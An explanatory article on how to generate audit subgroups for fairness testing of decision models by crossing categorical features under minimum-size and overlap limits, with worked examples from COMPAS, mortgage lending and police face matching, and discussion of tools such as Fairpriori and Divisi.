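# Automatically generated subgroups for fairness audits: crossing categorical features under size and overlap limits

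## What is an audit subgroup, and why does the choice of groups matter?

A fairness audit measures whether a model used in decisions about people works worse for some groups than for others. The model might score job applicants, loan requests or defendants awaiting trial. For each person in a test set, the auditor needs the model's decision, the true outcome as far as it is known (for example, whether a borrower repaid), and features such as sex, age band or occupation. The auditor then picks a metric, computes it for each group, and compares the results. An *audit subgroup* is any set of people, defined by feature values, for whom the auditor measures the model's behaviour separately, such as "women" or "women in manual jobs". The *gap* of a subgroup is the difference between the metric's value in that subgroup and its value in the whole population, or in another reference that the auditor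 states.

Developers usually judge a model by its average performance, but Debelak (2026) warns in *FairTree* that such averages can miss changes in performance within particular subgroups. For example, a model that errs on 50 people in 1,000 has an overall error rate of 5%. If 23 of those errors fall in a group of 100 people, that group's error rate is 23% and everyone else's is 3%.

Many audits also have a legal purpose. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which discrimination law or policy forbids unequal treatment. Under European Union law, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking practice would put people who share such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has an objective justification. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*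 that this definition covers disadvantage that has not happened yet, so an auditor can look for it before anyone deploys the model. A gap alone does not prove discrimination, but it may shift the burden of proof to the organisation behind the model. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify how to measure bias.

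### What the auditor compares

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 40 of them are suitable. The model accepts 32 of the suitable applicants and 6 of the unsuitable ones. Most audits rely on some version of these four metrics:

- The selection rate is the share of people who receive the positive decision: 38 of 100, or 38%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true outcome who nevertheless receive the positive decision: 6 of the 60 unsuitable applicants, or 10%.
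- The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive true outcome whom the model turns down: 8 of the 40 suitable applicants, or 20%.
- Calibration is the agreement between scores and outcomes: if the model gives 50 applicants a score of 0.7, about 35 of them should turn out to be suitable.

"Positive" here means only the outcome the model predicts, which may be good or bad for the person. In hiring, false negatives are the people wronged because they are denied a job, while in a search for suspects, false positives are wronged because they are flagged by mistake.

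An audit can reach different conclusions about the same model and groups depending on the metric it uses. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, trains a simple hiring model on synthetic data and compares three gender groups. The selection rate is 22.6% for men, 14.9% for women and 10.8% for non-binary applicants, the smallest group. The false negative rate, which is the share of suitable applicants the model rejects, is 18.9% for men, 26.1% for women and 35.7% for non-binary applicants. But false positive rates differ by only about three percentage points, and the share of accepted applicants who are suitable is similar across the groups, at 77% to 82%.

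Better modelling will not usually remove the conflict. For example, a model might have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in each of two groups of 100 people, where 50 people are suitable in the first group and 20 in the second. It accepts 40 suitable and 5 unsuitable people in the first group, and 16 suitable and 8 unsuitable people in the second. Despite equal error rates, the selection rates are 45% and 24%, and the share of accepted people who are suitable is 89% in the first group and 67% in the second. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label, and the developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Grazioso and colleagues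 explain that both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates.

An auditor therefore has to choose a metric and defend the choice. The same is true of the groups, but auditors usually take a short list as given, such as men and women, a few racial categories, and perhaps some age bands. These are *hand-chosen groups*, which a person or a law names before the audit, usually by one or two protected attributes.

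### A model that passes every single-attribute comparison

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed with a toy example how badly a short list can fail. Half of an imaginary population is black and half white; half are men and half women; and race and gender are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. The model accepts black men and white women and rejects everybody else. With 400 people the acceptances look like this:

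| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Black and white together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Suppose a model rejects every black woman but accepts 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of black people and 50% of white people. An auditor who compares only men with women and black people with white people will find no gap in acceptance rates.

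Switching to another metric does not help. Suppose the true outcome is a coin toss, unrelated to race or gender. The false positive rate is then 50% for men, women, black people and white people, but 100% for black men and white women and 0% for black women and white men. The problem comes from averaging. The selection rate for women is the average of the rates for black women and white women, weighted by their numbers, so rates of 0% and 100% can produce the same average as rates of 50% and 50%.

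Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to secure a result, and they stress that it can be inadvertent. Nobody has to intend it; a model that an ordinary training method has fitted to real data can show the same pattern in milder form. (Deliberate *cherry-picking*, choosing which groups to report because of the result they give, is a separate danger, and a reason to settle the list of groups by a fixed rule.)

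An audit should check broad groups, such as women, as well as combinations, such as black women. If the selection rate is exactly equal in all the combinations, it is also equal for each single attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes, but the reverse does not hold. Real audits, however, allow some tolerance, and then a broad group can fail even though every combination passes. Kearns and colleagues, for example, multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit. Suppose four groups are the same size, and a model accepts 40% of black women and of white women, and 60% of black men and of white men. Each combination is 10 percentage points away from the overall 50% and holds a quarter of the people, so its product is 2.5 points. Women as a whole are also 10 points away but make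 up half of the people, so their product is 5 points. With a limit of 3, all four combinations pass and women as a whole fail. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) makes the same point and recommends monitoring both levels, partly because unfair treatment of all women would be hard to justify socially even if most smaller groups did well.

### The same effect in a police face search

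The toy model is deliberately extreme. A milder real case comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the face-matching software behind the UK's Police National Database. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a store of reference images and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. A false positive occurs when the person is not in the store and the software returns somebody anyway. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches of that kind, with photographs of 401 recruited subjects against about 180,000 reference images. At a threshold of 0.8 the false positive rates were:

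| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All subjects | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Unlike in the toy example, comparisons by race or gender alone do reveal a problem here, but they don't show that it is concentrated among Black women. The false positive rate for Black subjects is twice the overall rate, which suggests a fault that affects Black people generally. But the rate for Black men is below the overall rate. Nearly all of the excess comes from searches for Black women, whose rate is more than three times the overall rate.

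The study included 60 Black women and 51 Black men. The standard error on the 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 15% would fit the data. Even 5% is far above 0.4%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The gaps also depend on the software's threshold. At 0.9, there were no false positives in any group and therefore no gaps, but the software found 91.9% of true matches instead of 99.0%.

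A false match could put someone whose picture is in the store on a list of possible suspects. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, and a trained operator and an investigating officer review any match before police act on it. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm.

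### Why the auditor cannot simply check every group

Finer groups can expose more unfairness, but checking every possible set of people would not be a useful audit. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model would then count as unfair to the people it got wrong. A model that is right about 950 people in 1,000, for example, has an error rate of 100% among the other 50. Every model that makes mistakes would fail such an audit, so the result would give no information about any particular one. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its sample instead of anything general.

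A size limit alone does not solve this. If a model errs on a fifth of the population, the people it errs on form a group large enough to pass any reasonable minimum. That group does not qualify because the auditor can only define it after seeing the errors. An audit subgroup has to be defined by features that people have regardless of what the model did, such as being a woman or being a manual worker.

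But that condition is not sufficient either. With enough features, a description fits only one person, such as a divorced nurse of 43 who was born in Portugal, rents a flat and has two children. If the model got that nurse wrong, this "group" also has an error rate of 100%, even though it is defined without reference to the model. So the auditor needs to restrict both how groups are defined and how small they can be. Kearns and colleagues do both. They take groups from a structured class, for example all combinations of protected attribute values, and they discount small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. They show that, given such a class and a large enough sample, the size-weighted gaps in the sample are close to the true ones for all the groups at once.

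Even a structured class of groups can be hard to manage. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) imagines a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which gives 2,520 combinations. The paper objects that nobody has said where to stop, and that each combination may need a large sample, which is hard to get. Kearns and colleagues deal with the large number of groups by using an algorithm that searches for the worst-treated one. The other option is a fixed rule that produces a manageable list of groups before anyone looks at the results.

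### The procedure

The rule first crosses the values of categorical features to produce candidate subgroups. It then drops every candidate that contains too few records. Finally, it goes through the remaining candidates in a fixed order and drops each one that largely repeats a subgroup already kept.

*Crossing* means combining values of different categorical features with "and", as in "woman and manual worker". A *candidate* is a subgroup that crossing produces, before the size and overlap limits apply. Its *depth* is the number of features in its definition, so "woman" has depth one and "woman and manual worker" has depth two. This rule treats features such as occupation and housing type the same way as sex, whereas Kearns and colleagues define their groups only by protected attributes.

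*Support* is the number or share of records that fall in a subgroup. If 90 people in a test set of 1,000 are women who work as nurses, the support of "woman and nurse" is 90, or 9%. The *minimum support* is the smallest support at which the auditor keeps a candidate subgroup. Published methods often set such a limit. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) builds subpopulations from combinations of attributes that people cannot change and keeps only those above a support threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, flags groups below its minimum instead of testing them, so readers at least learn that the group exists and that there was too little data to assess it.

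*Overlap* is the extent to which two subgroups contain the same records. It is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of records in both subgroups divided by the number in at least one. The index runs from 0 for subgroups with no records in common to 1 for identical subgroups. Suppose the test set has 100 nurses, of whom 90 are women. "Nurse" and "woman and nurse" share 90 records and together cover 100, so their overlap is 0.9, and a metric will nearly always have similar values on both. If the set has 500 women, "woman" and "nurse" also share 90 records but together cover 510, so their overlap is about 0.18. The *maximum overlap* is the largest value allowed between a candidate and any subgroup already kept. At a maximum of 0.8, an auditor who had kept "nurse" would drop "woman and nurse" but still report "woman".

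## How are subgroups generated from categorical features?

The subgroups that crossing produces depend on four earlier decisions: which features to cross, how to divide continuous features into ranges, whether to merge rare values, and how many features a subgroup may combine. An auditor who wants the list of subgroups to be independent of the results has to make all four decisions before measuring any gap.

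### Choosing the features

A group can appear on the list only if the features that define it are in the table. An auditor who follows *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* and crosses only attributes that people cannot change will get "woman born abroad" as a candidate, but not "woman who rents". Medical records, by contrast, hold too many features. A fairness specialist whom Sivaraman, Li and Perer interviewed for *Divisi* (2025) had thousands of diagnosis codes and used a literature review to justify keeping only those already known to show disparities. That is defensible, but it excludes any disparity that nobody has noticed yet.

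The decision under audit must stay out of the definitions. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, searched 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area for common combinations of up to four values. They used 11 features, one of which was the lender's decision, and kept combinations that covered at least 10% of applications. They found 819, but no rule that led from race, sex or ethnicity to denial. Yet lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 23.9% of applicants overall. Black applicants made up 15.6% of the data, so "Black and denied" covered only about 6% and fell below the limit. Had the decision served as the metric instead, "Black" would have passed the limit with a gap of nearly 15 percentage points. (A lower limit alone would not have produced the rule "Black, therefore denied",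 since Rathod and colleagues also required a rule to be right at least half the time.)

Missing values can cause a similar problem. Rathod and colleagues point out that lenders report an interest rate only for loans they grant. An auditor who crossed interest rate with other features and dropped incomplete records would therefore lose every denied application.

### Binning continuous features

Only categorical features can be crossed, so the auditor first has to cut a numeric feature such as age or income into ranges, or bins. *The Impact of Discretization Method on the Detection of Six Types* (2020) describes the two standard methods that ignore the outcome. Equal-width bins cover ranges of the same length, while equal-frequency bins hold the same number of records. The two methods produce very different bins when a feature is skewed. Incomes in the mortgage data run from $16,000 to $1,025,000,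 so five equal-width bins would each span about $200,000, and most applicants would fall in the lowest one. Five equal-frequency bins hold about 20,700 applicants each.

The position of the cuts also decides which gaps the audit can find. Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery*, give an example from the COMPAS data, where "positive" means a high-risk rating:

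| Group | Share of defendants | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 100% | 8.8% |
| More than 3 prior offences | 29% | 21.9% |
| More than 8 prior offences | 11% | 38.4% |
| Under 27 | 31% | 15.5% |
| Under 27, more than 3 prior offences | 5% | 37.7% |

Narrow bins work well alone but badly in combination, because the combined subgroups can be too small to keep. Splitting prior offences at eight shows a much larger gap than splitting at three, but only 1% of defendants are under 27 with more than eight prior offences. A minimum support of 5% excludes that subgroup, so the auditor learns nothing about young defendants with long records.

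Pastor and colleagues avoid the choice by nesting the bins. Their tree for prior offences has five narrow ranges at the bottom and three wider ones above them, and any of the eight can be used in a combination. This makes the list of subgroups longer, and many of them contain others. Their method also places the cuts where they best separate high and low error rates, so the groups depend partly on the results. An auditor who wants a fixed rule can keep the nesting but take the cuts from quantiles or the law, or learn them on separate data.

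The mix of demographic groups can also differ from bin to bin. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Rathod et al., 2025) warns that poor binning can magnify bias in later analysis, and proposes boundaries that keep the mix in each bin close to the overall mix. In the mortgage data, where Black applicants earn $99,000 on average and white applicants $139,000, equal-frequency income bins let a racial group's share of a bin differ from its overall share by up to 9.6 percentage points. Rathod and colleagues found no valid boundaries that reduced this to 3, 4 or 5 points. They managed 8 points, but bin sizes were then on average 29% away from equal, and the rules that predicted denial stayed exactly the same. The adjustment seems not worth making for a subgroup audit, because an auditor who crosses income with race can see how the two combine.

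### Merging rare values

A value that few people share falls below the minimum support, both alone and in every combination. The usual remedy is to merge it with other values. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) suggest grouping similar values or moving up a hierarchy, for example from town to region, in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*.

Merging by size alone is risky. Four of the seven racial categories in the mortgage data each hold less than 3% of applicants:

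| Category | Applicants | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (co-applicants of different races) | 2,219 | 15.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 691 | 40.8% |
| Two or more minority races | 281 | 49.1% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 171 | 45.6% |

An "other" category made of all four would have a denial rate of about 25%, almost the same as the overall 23.9%, so the audit would find no disparity. Without the joint applications, the rate is about 44%. The auditor should decide which values to merge by what they mean, not by their denial rates. A joint application describes a couple, while the other three categories describe a person's background, which is a reason to leave joint applications out. The audit should state which values it merged.

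### Counting the candidates

Suppose feature *j* has *k_j* values. A candidate either fixes the feature at one of those values or leaves it out, which makes *k_j* + 1 options. Multiplying the options for all *n* features gives every possible definition, including the one that leaves out every feature and so describes the whole population. Subtracting that one gives:

number of candidates = (*k*₁ + 1) × (*k*₂ + 1) × … × (*k_n* + 1) − 1

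Three two-valued features give 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 candidate subgroups. Six use one feature, 12 use two and 8 use all three.

The full cross-product instead requires a value for every feature, so it has only *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k_n* cells, or 8 in this example. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness metric for explanations of a model's decisions, builds its groups this way from protected features. Each person belongs to exactly one group, which makes the groups easy to add up, but they don't include "women", or "black women" once the table has a third feature. The hypothetical survey in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* has 2,520 full combinations, but 7 × 8 × 21 × 4 − 1 = 4,703 candidates when every feature is optional. Each respondent then belongs to 15 candidates, one for every non-empty selection of the four features, because broad and narrow groups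 are checked together.

A maximum depth keeps the total down. If all *n* features have *k* values, the number of candidates at depth *d* is the number of ways to pick *d* features out of *n*, times *k* to the power *d*. For 100 two-valued features and a maximum depth of three:

| Depth | Sets of features | Candidates per set | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 | 19,800 |
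| 3 | 161,700 | 8 | 1,293,600 |
| Total | | | 1,313,600 |

Nearly all of the candidates combine three features, the most the limit allows. Allowing a fourth would add almost 63 million candidates, and with no limit the total would be 3¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The limit also keeps definitions readable. One of the data scientists who tested Divisi for Sivaraman and colleagues said that people usually don't want to go very deep. But the limit hides any problem that appears only when four features are combined, however many people it affects.

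### Skipping groups that cannot be large enough

A computer can count 1.3 million groups, but it rarely has to, because adding a condition to a group's definition never adds people to the group. For example, women in manual jobs cannot outnumber women or manual workers. If a group is below the minimum support, every narrower group inside it is too, so the program can skip those groups without counting them. This is called the Apriori rule, after the algorithm that Agrawal and Srikant designed in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (1994) to find products that shoppers often buy together.

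The algorithm works level by level. It counts the single values and keeps those that are large enough, then builds pairs from the survivors, then triples from the surviving pairs. Before counting a triple, it checks that all three of the pairs inside it survived. Take 100 employees and a minimum support of 15:

| | Manual, full-time | Manual, part-time | Office, full-time | Office, part-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
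| Women | 4 | 7 | 26 | 13 |
| Men | 26 | 2 | 19 | 3 |

All six single values pass, and the smallest group, part-time workers, has 25 members. Three of the 12 pairs fail: women in manual jobs (11), men who work part-time (5) and part-time manual workers (9). The algorithm skips four of the eight triples because each contains at least one of these failed pairs. These are the two groups of women in manual jobs and the two groups of men who work part-time, and the table shows that none has more than 7 members. The algorithm counts the other four triples. It keeps women in full-time office jobs, men in full-time manual jobs and men in full-time office jobs, and drops women in part-time office jobs (13). In total, it counts 22 of the 26 candidates and keeps 18.

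Skipping four counts saves little, but a group that fails earlier eliminates more combinations. Among 100 two-valued features, a single value that fails at depth one eliminates 19,602 pairs and triples. The same process removes impossible combinations. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of teenagers with graduate degrees, a group too small for its subgroups to need counting.

The rule helps least when nearly everyone shares the same values. Suppose a dataset has 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, each of which applies to 1% of patients. Any three "no" answers together still describe at least 97% of patients, so all 161,700 such triples pass. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by crossing only the "yes" values.

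No similar shortcut exists for gaps, because average performance can rise or fall as a group gets narrower, as Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) note in *HiBug2*, a tool for finding the weaknesses of image models. In Kearns and colleagues' toy example, a program that stopped at "women" and "black people" because neither group has a gap would never check black women.

### An exact tool: Fairpriori

*Fairpriori* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) computes the fairness metric during the Apriori count. Most metrics are fractions, so each person contributes to the numerator, the denominator, both or neither. For the share of positive predictions that are correct, a true positive adds one to both, a false positive adds one to the denominator, and everyone else adds nothing. The program adds up these contributions as it counts a group's members, then divides the numerator by the denominator and subtracts the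 value for the whole dataset to get the gap. It outputs a table of groups with their support, metric and gap.

Because Fairpriori counts exhaustively, it misses only the groups its limits exclude, but its default limits exclude many. It keeps groups that hold at least half the records and combine at most two features. On the COMPAS data, these settings return three single-feature groups: defendants aged 25 to 45, African-American defendants, and men. When Zhou and colleagues lower the minimum to 25%, eight groups appear. One is African-American men, 36% of whom their test model rates low-risk, compared with 56% of all defendants. Women are still excluded because they make up only 19% of the data.

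Fairpriori was faster than the other tools in all but one of the speed comparisons. With a minimum support of 10% and up to three features, it took 0.07 seconds on the 6,171 COMPAS records, while an older tool called Themis took 331 seconds. Themis was slower partly because it rereads the data repeatedly, which its users could improve. On 101,762 hospital records, Fairpriori took 29 seconds and TestSGD took 59 minutes. TestSGD also uses Apriori, but then measures each group separately on samples. The exception was the most demanding test, in which the auditing program of Kearns and colleagues took 17 seconds and Fairpriori took 27, but that program returns only one group, while Fairpriori returned 2,783.

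Fairpriori handles only two outcomes, positive and not positive. Its published definitions of the false positive and false negative rates also differ from the usual ones. It divides false positives by all positive predictions instead of all negative true outcomes, and it treats false negatives in a similar way. An auditor should check these denominators before comparing Fairpriori's figures with those of another tool.

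### An approximate tool: Divisi

Exact methods scale poorly to thousands of features. Sivaraman and colleagues designed Divisi for such data. It picks some records at random, 100 by default, and considers only groups that contain at least one of them. For each record, it scores every single-feature group the record belongs to and keeps the best 50. It then extends each of those by one more of the record's features, drops any group with less than 1% of the data, keeps the best 50 again, and extends once more. With 100 features, a record belongs to 161,700 three-feature groups, and Divisi examines at most 4,900 of them for each scoring function.

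It was about as fast as an exhaustive search on datasets with 12 and 22 features. On 200,000 restaurant and business reviews with 2,000 features, it was up to a hundred times faster, and a comparison method based on frequent combinations ran out of memory.

Divisi can miss a group in two ways. First, the random sample may contain none of its members. If a group makes up a share *p* of the data, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes no one from it is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the default of 100 records, that chance is 0.6% for a group that makes up 5% of the data but 37% for one that makes up 1%, the smallest size Divisi reports. Larger samples help, and so does sampling only from the model's errors. Second, the search may miss a group that is in the sample because the broader groups leading to it rank too low. With many features, "women" and "black people" might both fall outside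 the best 50, and the search would then never reach black women. *Subgroup Discovery* (Atzmueller, 2015) describes such searches as generally trading completeness for speed.

Another drawback for audits is that Divisi's scores usually depend on the model's errors, so a different model or a different random sample can produce a different list of groups from the same people. That variation suits exploration, which is Divisi's purpose. A fixed rule needs exhaustive counting, which is fast enough for a table with a few dozen features.

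### Images and text

Software can create categorical features for photographs and free text, which have no columns to cross. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the words in a set of chatbot prompts into 5,000 clusters and recorded whether each prompt contained any word from each cluster. Divisi then searched 75,000 prompts in about six seconds for groups that often drew unsafe answers. Both recorded answers were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that contained words from both a law-enforcement cluster and a "law, laws" cluster. The rate was 80% for the law-enforcement cluster alone and 52% for the "law, laws" cluster alone.

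HiBug2 does the same for images, using a GPT model that accepts images as input. The model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, clutter and sharpness. It then lists the permitted values, or tags, for each attribute and gives every image one tag per attribute, with "not visible" as an option. This produces an ordinary table, so HiBug2 can cross the tags level by level, dropping any combination with fewer than 10 images. Chen and colleagues report that this was about 115 times faster than brute force for combinations of three attributes and 510 times faster for four. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on tagging, which took around half an hour for 10,000 images. For models that locate people's joints in photographs, the groups with poor results often involved people who were lying down, wore black or had crossed their legs.

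Inconsistent tags split people who belong in the same group. An earlier version of the tool used "young", "teens" and "12" as separate values of age, so similar children could end up in three groups, each possibly too small to keep. Limiting tags to a predefined set of values largely solves this.

Wrong tags are harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues argue that a few of them will not change a group's average. That is true of large groups, but in a group of 10 images one wrong tag can move the error rate by 10 percentage points. The argument also fails for rare attributes, even when the tagger is good. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 photographs are lying down, the audited model errs on 30% of them and on 10% of everybody else, and the tagger is right 95% of the time. It correctly tags 19 of the 20, but it also tags 49 of the other 980 as lying down. The resulting group has 68 members, most of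 whom are upright, and an expected error rate of about 16%. The measured difference shrinks from 20 points to less than 6, and a group that was too small to meet a minimum size of 50 now passes. Crossing tags makes this worse. If errors are independent, three tags that are each 95% accurate are all correct for only 86% of images.

Tagging errors can also be correlated with the audited model's errors. A dark or blurred photograph can cause errors in both the tagger and the model, and the audit may then attribute a problem with image quality to a group of people. Before crossing tags, an auditor should have people check a sample of them, with extra images for rare tag values.

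## Why must a subgroup have a minimum size?

Crossing produces many subgroups with only a few members, and an error rate measured on a few people is a poor guide to how the model treats everyone who fits the description. Suppose the model's true error rate for women in manual jobs is 10%, and the test set contains *n* such women. The observed rate will miss 10% by some chance amount. The typical size of the miss is the standard error, where *p* is the true rate:

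standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

In about 95% of samples, the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That distance is the margin of error.

| People in the subgroup | Expected errors | 95% margin | Likely observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 8.3 points | 1.7% to 18.3% |
| 500 | 50 | 2.6 points | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.8 points | 9.2% to 10.8% |

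Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people in the subgroup. Adding people outside the subgroup barely helps. If the auditor compares 50 women in manual jobs with 950 other people who have the same error rate, the margin of error on the difference is 8.5 points, nearly all of it because there are only 50 women in the subgroup.

Small groups therefore fill the top of any list sorted by gap in error rate. A group of 50 with a true error rate of 10% will have a measured rate of 20% or more about one time in 40, while a group of 500 almost never will. If an audit covered 400 groups of 50, all with that same true rate, about ten would appear to have at least double it. A minimum size reduces the number of these chance findings, though a long list still needs a correction for multiple testing.

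### Which people count

The *n* in the formula is the number of people in the metric's denominator, which can be much smaller than the subgroup. A false positive rate uses only people whose true outcome is negative. If 450 of the 500 borrowers in a subgroup repay their loans, only the other 50 can be false positives. The margin on a 10% false positive rate is then 8.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if *n* were 500.

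*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) audits predictions of death among hospital patients across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. One subgroup is not small overall, but only five of its patients died, so its sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model predicted) can only be a multiple of 20%. Sensitivity ranges from 33% to 100% across the 30 combinations, partly because some of them contain so few cases.

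The minimum should therefore apply to the number of people the metric uses, meaning those whose true outcome is negative for a false positive rate, or positive for a false negative rate. The Apriori shortcut still works, because narrowing a group never increases either count. The list of groups also stays the same whichever model the auditor tests, because the true outcomes don't depend on the model.

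The share of accepted people who are suitable has a denominator that depends on the model, because it counts the people the model accepted. Setting a minimum on that number would let the model's decisions affect which groups the audit covers. If the model accepted almost nobody from a group, the audit would drop that group. For this metric, the auditor can instead choose groups by total size and mark those with too few acceptances to measure.

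### How small is too small?

Below a certain size, a subgroup cannot produce a conclusive result however badly the model treats it. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a resolution limit and calculate it for the selection rate. Their test asks whether the difference between a group and everyone else could plausibly be chance, at the usual 5% level. The answer depends on how many people the model refuses overall:

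| Share refused overall | Refusals needed to show worse treatment |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 in a group of 10 |
| 50% | 9 in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 in a group of 35 |

The last row is easy to check. It assumes that the model refuses 90% of people regardless of group, as a hiring tool for a popular job easily could. The model will then refuse all 35 members of a group with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction. A group of 30 would pass this test even if the model refused every member.

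These figures assume that the records are an independent random sample and that the auditor tests one group, chosen in advance. In the groups of 10, a refusal rate must be 30 to 40 points above the overall rate to count, and detecting smaller gaps takes far more people.

The standard error formula is unreliable in tiny groups. If the model selects none of a group's members, the observed *p* is 0, so the formula gives a standard error of 0 and the result looks certain. Ferrara and colleagues show this with census data and a model that predicts high incomes. One group, girls under 18 in the "other" race category, has only two members, and the model selects neither. The usual formula puts the group's gap in selection rate between −20.4 and −19.2 points. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the sample from itself, gives the same interval because every redraw of the group contains only unselected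 people.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method instead. It assumes that all rates are equally plausible, then updates on the data. For the two girls, it gives an interval from −19.0 to +48.8 points, which is too wide to be informative. They switch to the usual formula only when the data contain at least 30 selected and 30 refused people both inside and outside the group. Over 20 random splits of the data, they found 1,159 violations when they used the usual formula for groups of almost any size, and 1,097 with the switch at 30. Similarly, the audit toolbox *meval* (2025) changes its formula for how well a model ranks people when a group has 50 members or fewer.

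Ferrara and colleagues use the figure of 30 to choose a formula and do not drop any group for being small. An auditor who reports sound intervals could likewise keep every candidate. But a list with thousands of intervals as wide as the one above would be useless, so a minimum size is still worth having.

### Seventeen attributes and eight billion people

Each yes-or-no attribute that an auditor adds to a full cross-product doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) prove how soon this makes a test unreliable. They compare a generic model with a personalised one that also uses *k* personal attributes. The test must determine whether personalisation lowers every group's error rate by at least ε or at least one group gains nothing. They score a test by the average of its false-alarm and miss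 rates, so guessing scores 50%.

To keep that score from exceeding 25% in the worst case, each group needs at least this many people:

minimum group size = ln(1 + 2*ᵏ*) / ln(1 + ε²)

For a gain of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 16 attributes, the formula gives a minimum of about 111,000 people per group. Splitting eight billion people equally into 65,536 groups puts 122,000 in each, which is enough. With 17 attributes, the minimum rises to 118,000 and the groups shrink to 61,000. So no test of that gain is reliable with 17 or more attributes, even if the data cover everyone on earth.

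Even a group of 61,000 people can be too small for an audit to detect that it misses out on a one-point gain. In the worst case, the personalised model corrects the prediction for about half the people and makes it wrong for the rest, so a group's net gain has a standard error of 0.4 points. A group that misses out on the gain is then about 2.5 standard errors below the others. With 131,072 groups, some 900 would fall that far below by chance, and the audit could not distinguish the one real case from them.

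The bound depends on this worst case, groups of equal size, and predictions that are either right or wrong. If the effects on individuals instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 23 attributes. The bound also applies only to groups defined by every attribute at once. With 17 evenly split attributes and a maximum depth of three, there are 6,018 candidates. Even the smallest would hold a billion of the eight billion people, so a depth limit excludes many of the small groups that a size limit would.

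With realistic data, the formula matters with far fewer attributes. For three attributes, each of the eight groups needs at least 22,000 people to test for a one-point gain, 880 for five points and 221 for ten. Even these sizes may not be sufficient. Cornelis and colleagues also used a hospital dataset to predict whether patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race to the model appeared to cut errors slightly for white patients and raise them by 2.2 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. But the test set had only 13,337 patients, 696 of them in that group, and any test for a gain of 0.2 points would have had a worst-case error of at least 40%.

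### Setting the limit

The simplest limit is a fixed count, such as 50 people. It guarantees roughly the same precision in every audit, but the number is often conventional, with no reason given.

Software more often sets the limit as a share of the data, and New York City's rule for hiring tools does the same, using 2%. A share helps keep the list of subgroups short, but the precision it gives depends on the size of the dataset. In the COMPAS data that Zhou and colleagues used, a limit of 1% is 62 people, and the margin of error on a 10% error rate is 7.5 percentage points. In their hospital data, the same limit is 1,018 people, and the margin is 1.8 points. In a dataset of ten million, it would exclude groups of 99,000 people, even though the auditor could measure their error rates almost exactly.

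A third option is to decide how large a gap would matter and work out how many people it takes to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% level, when everyone else is a much larger group, the approximate number is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / δ²

| Gap worth detecting | People needed at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 |
| 5 points | 280 |
| 2 points | 1,800 |
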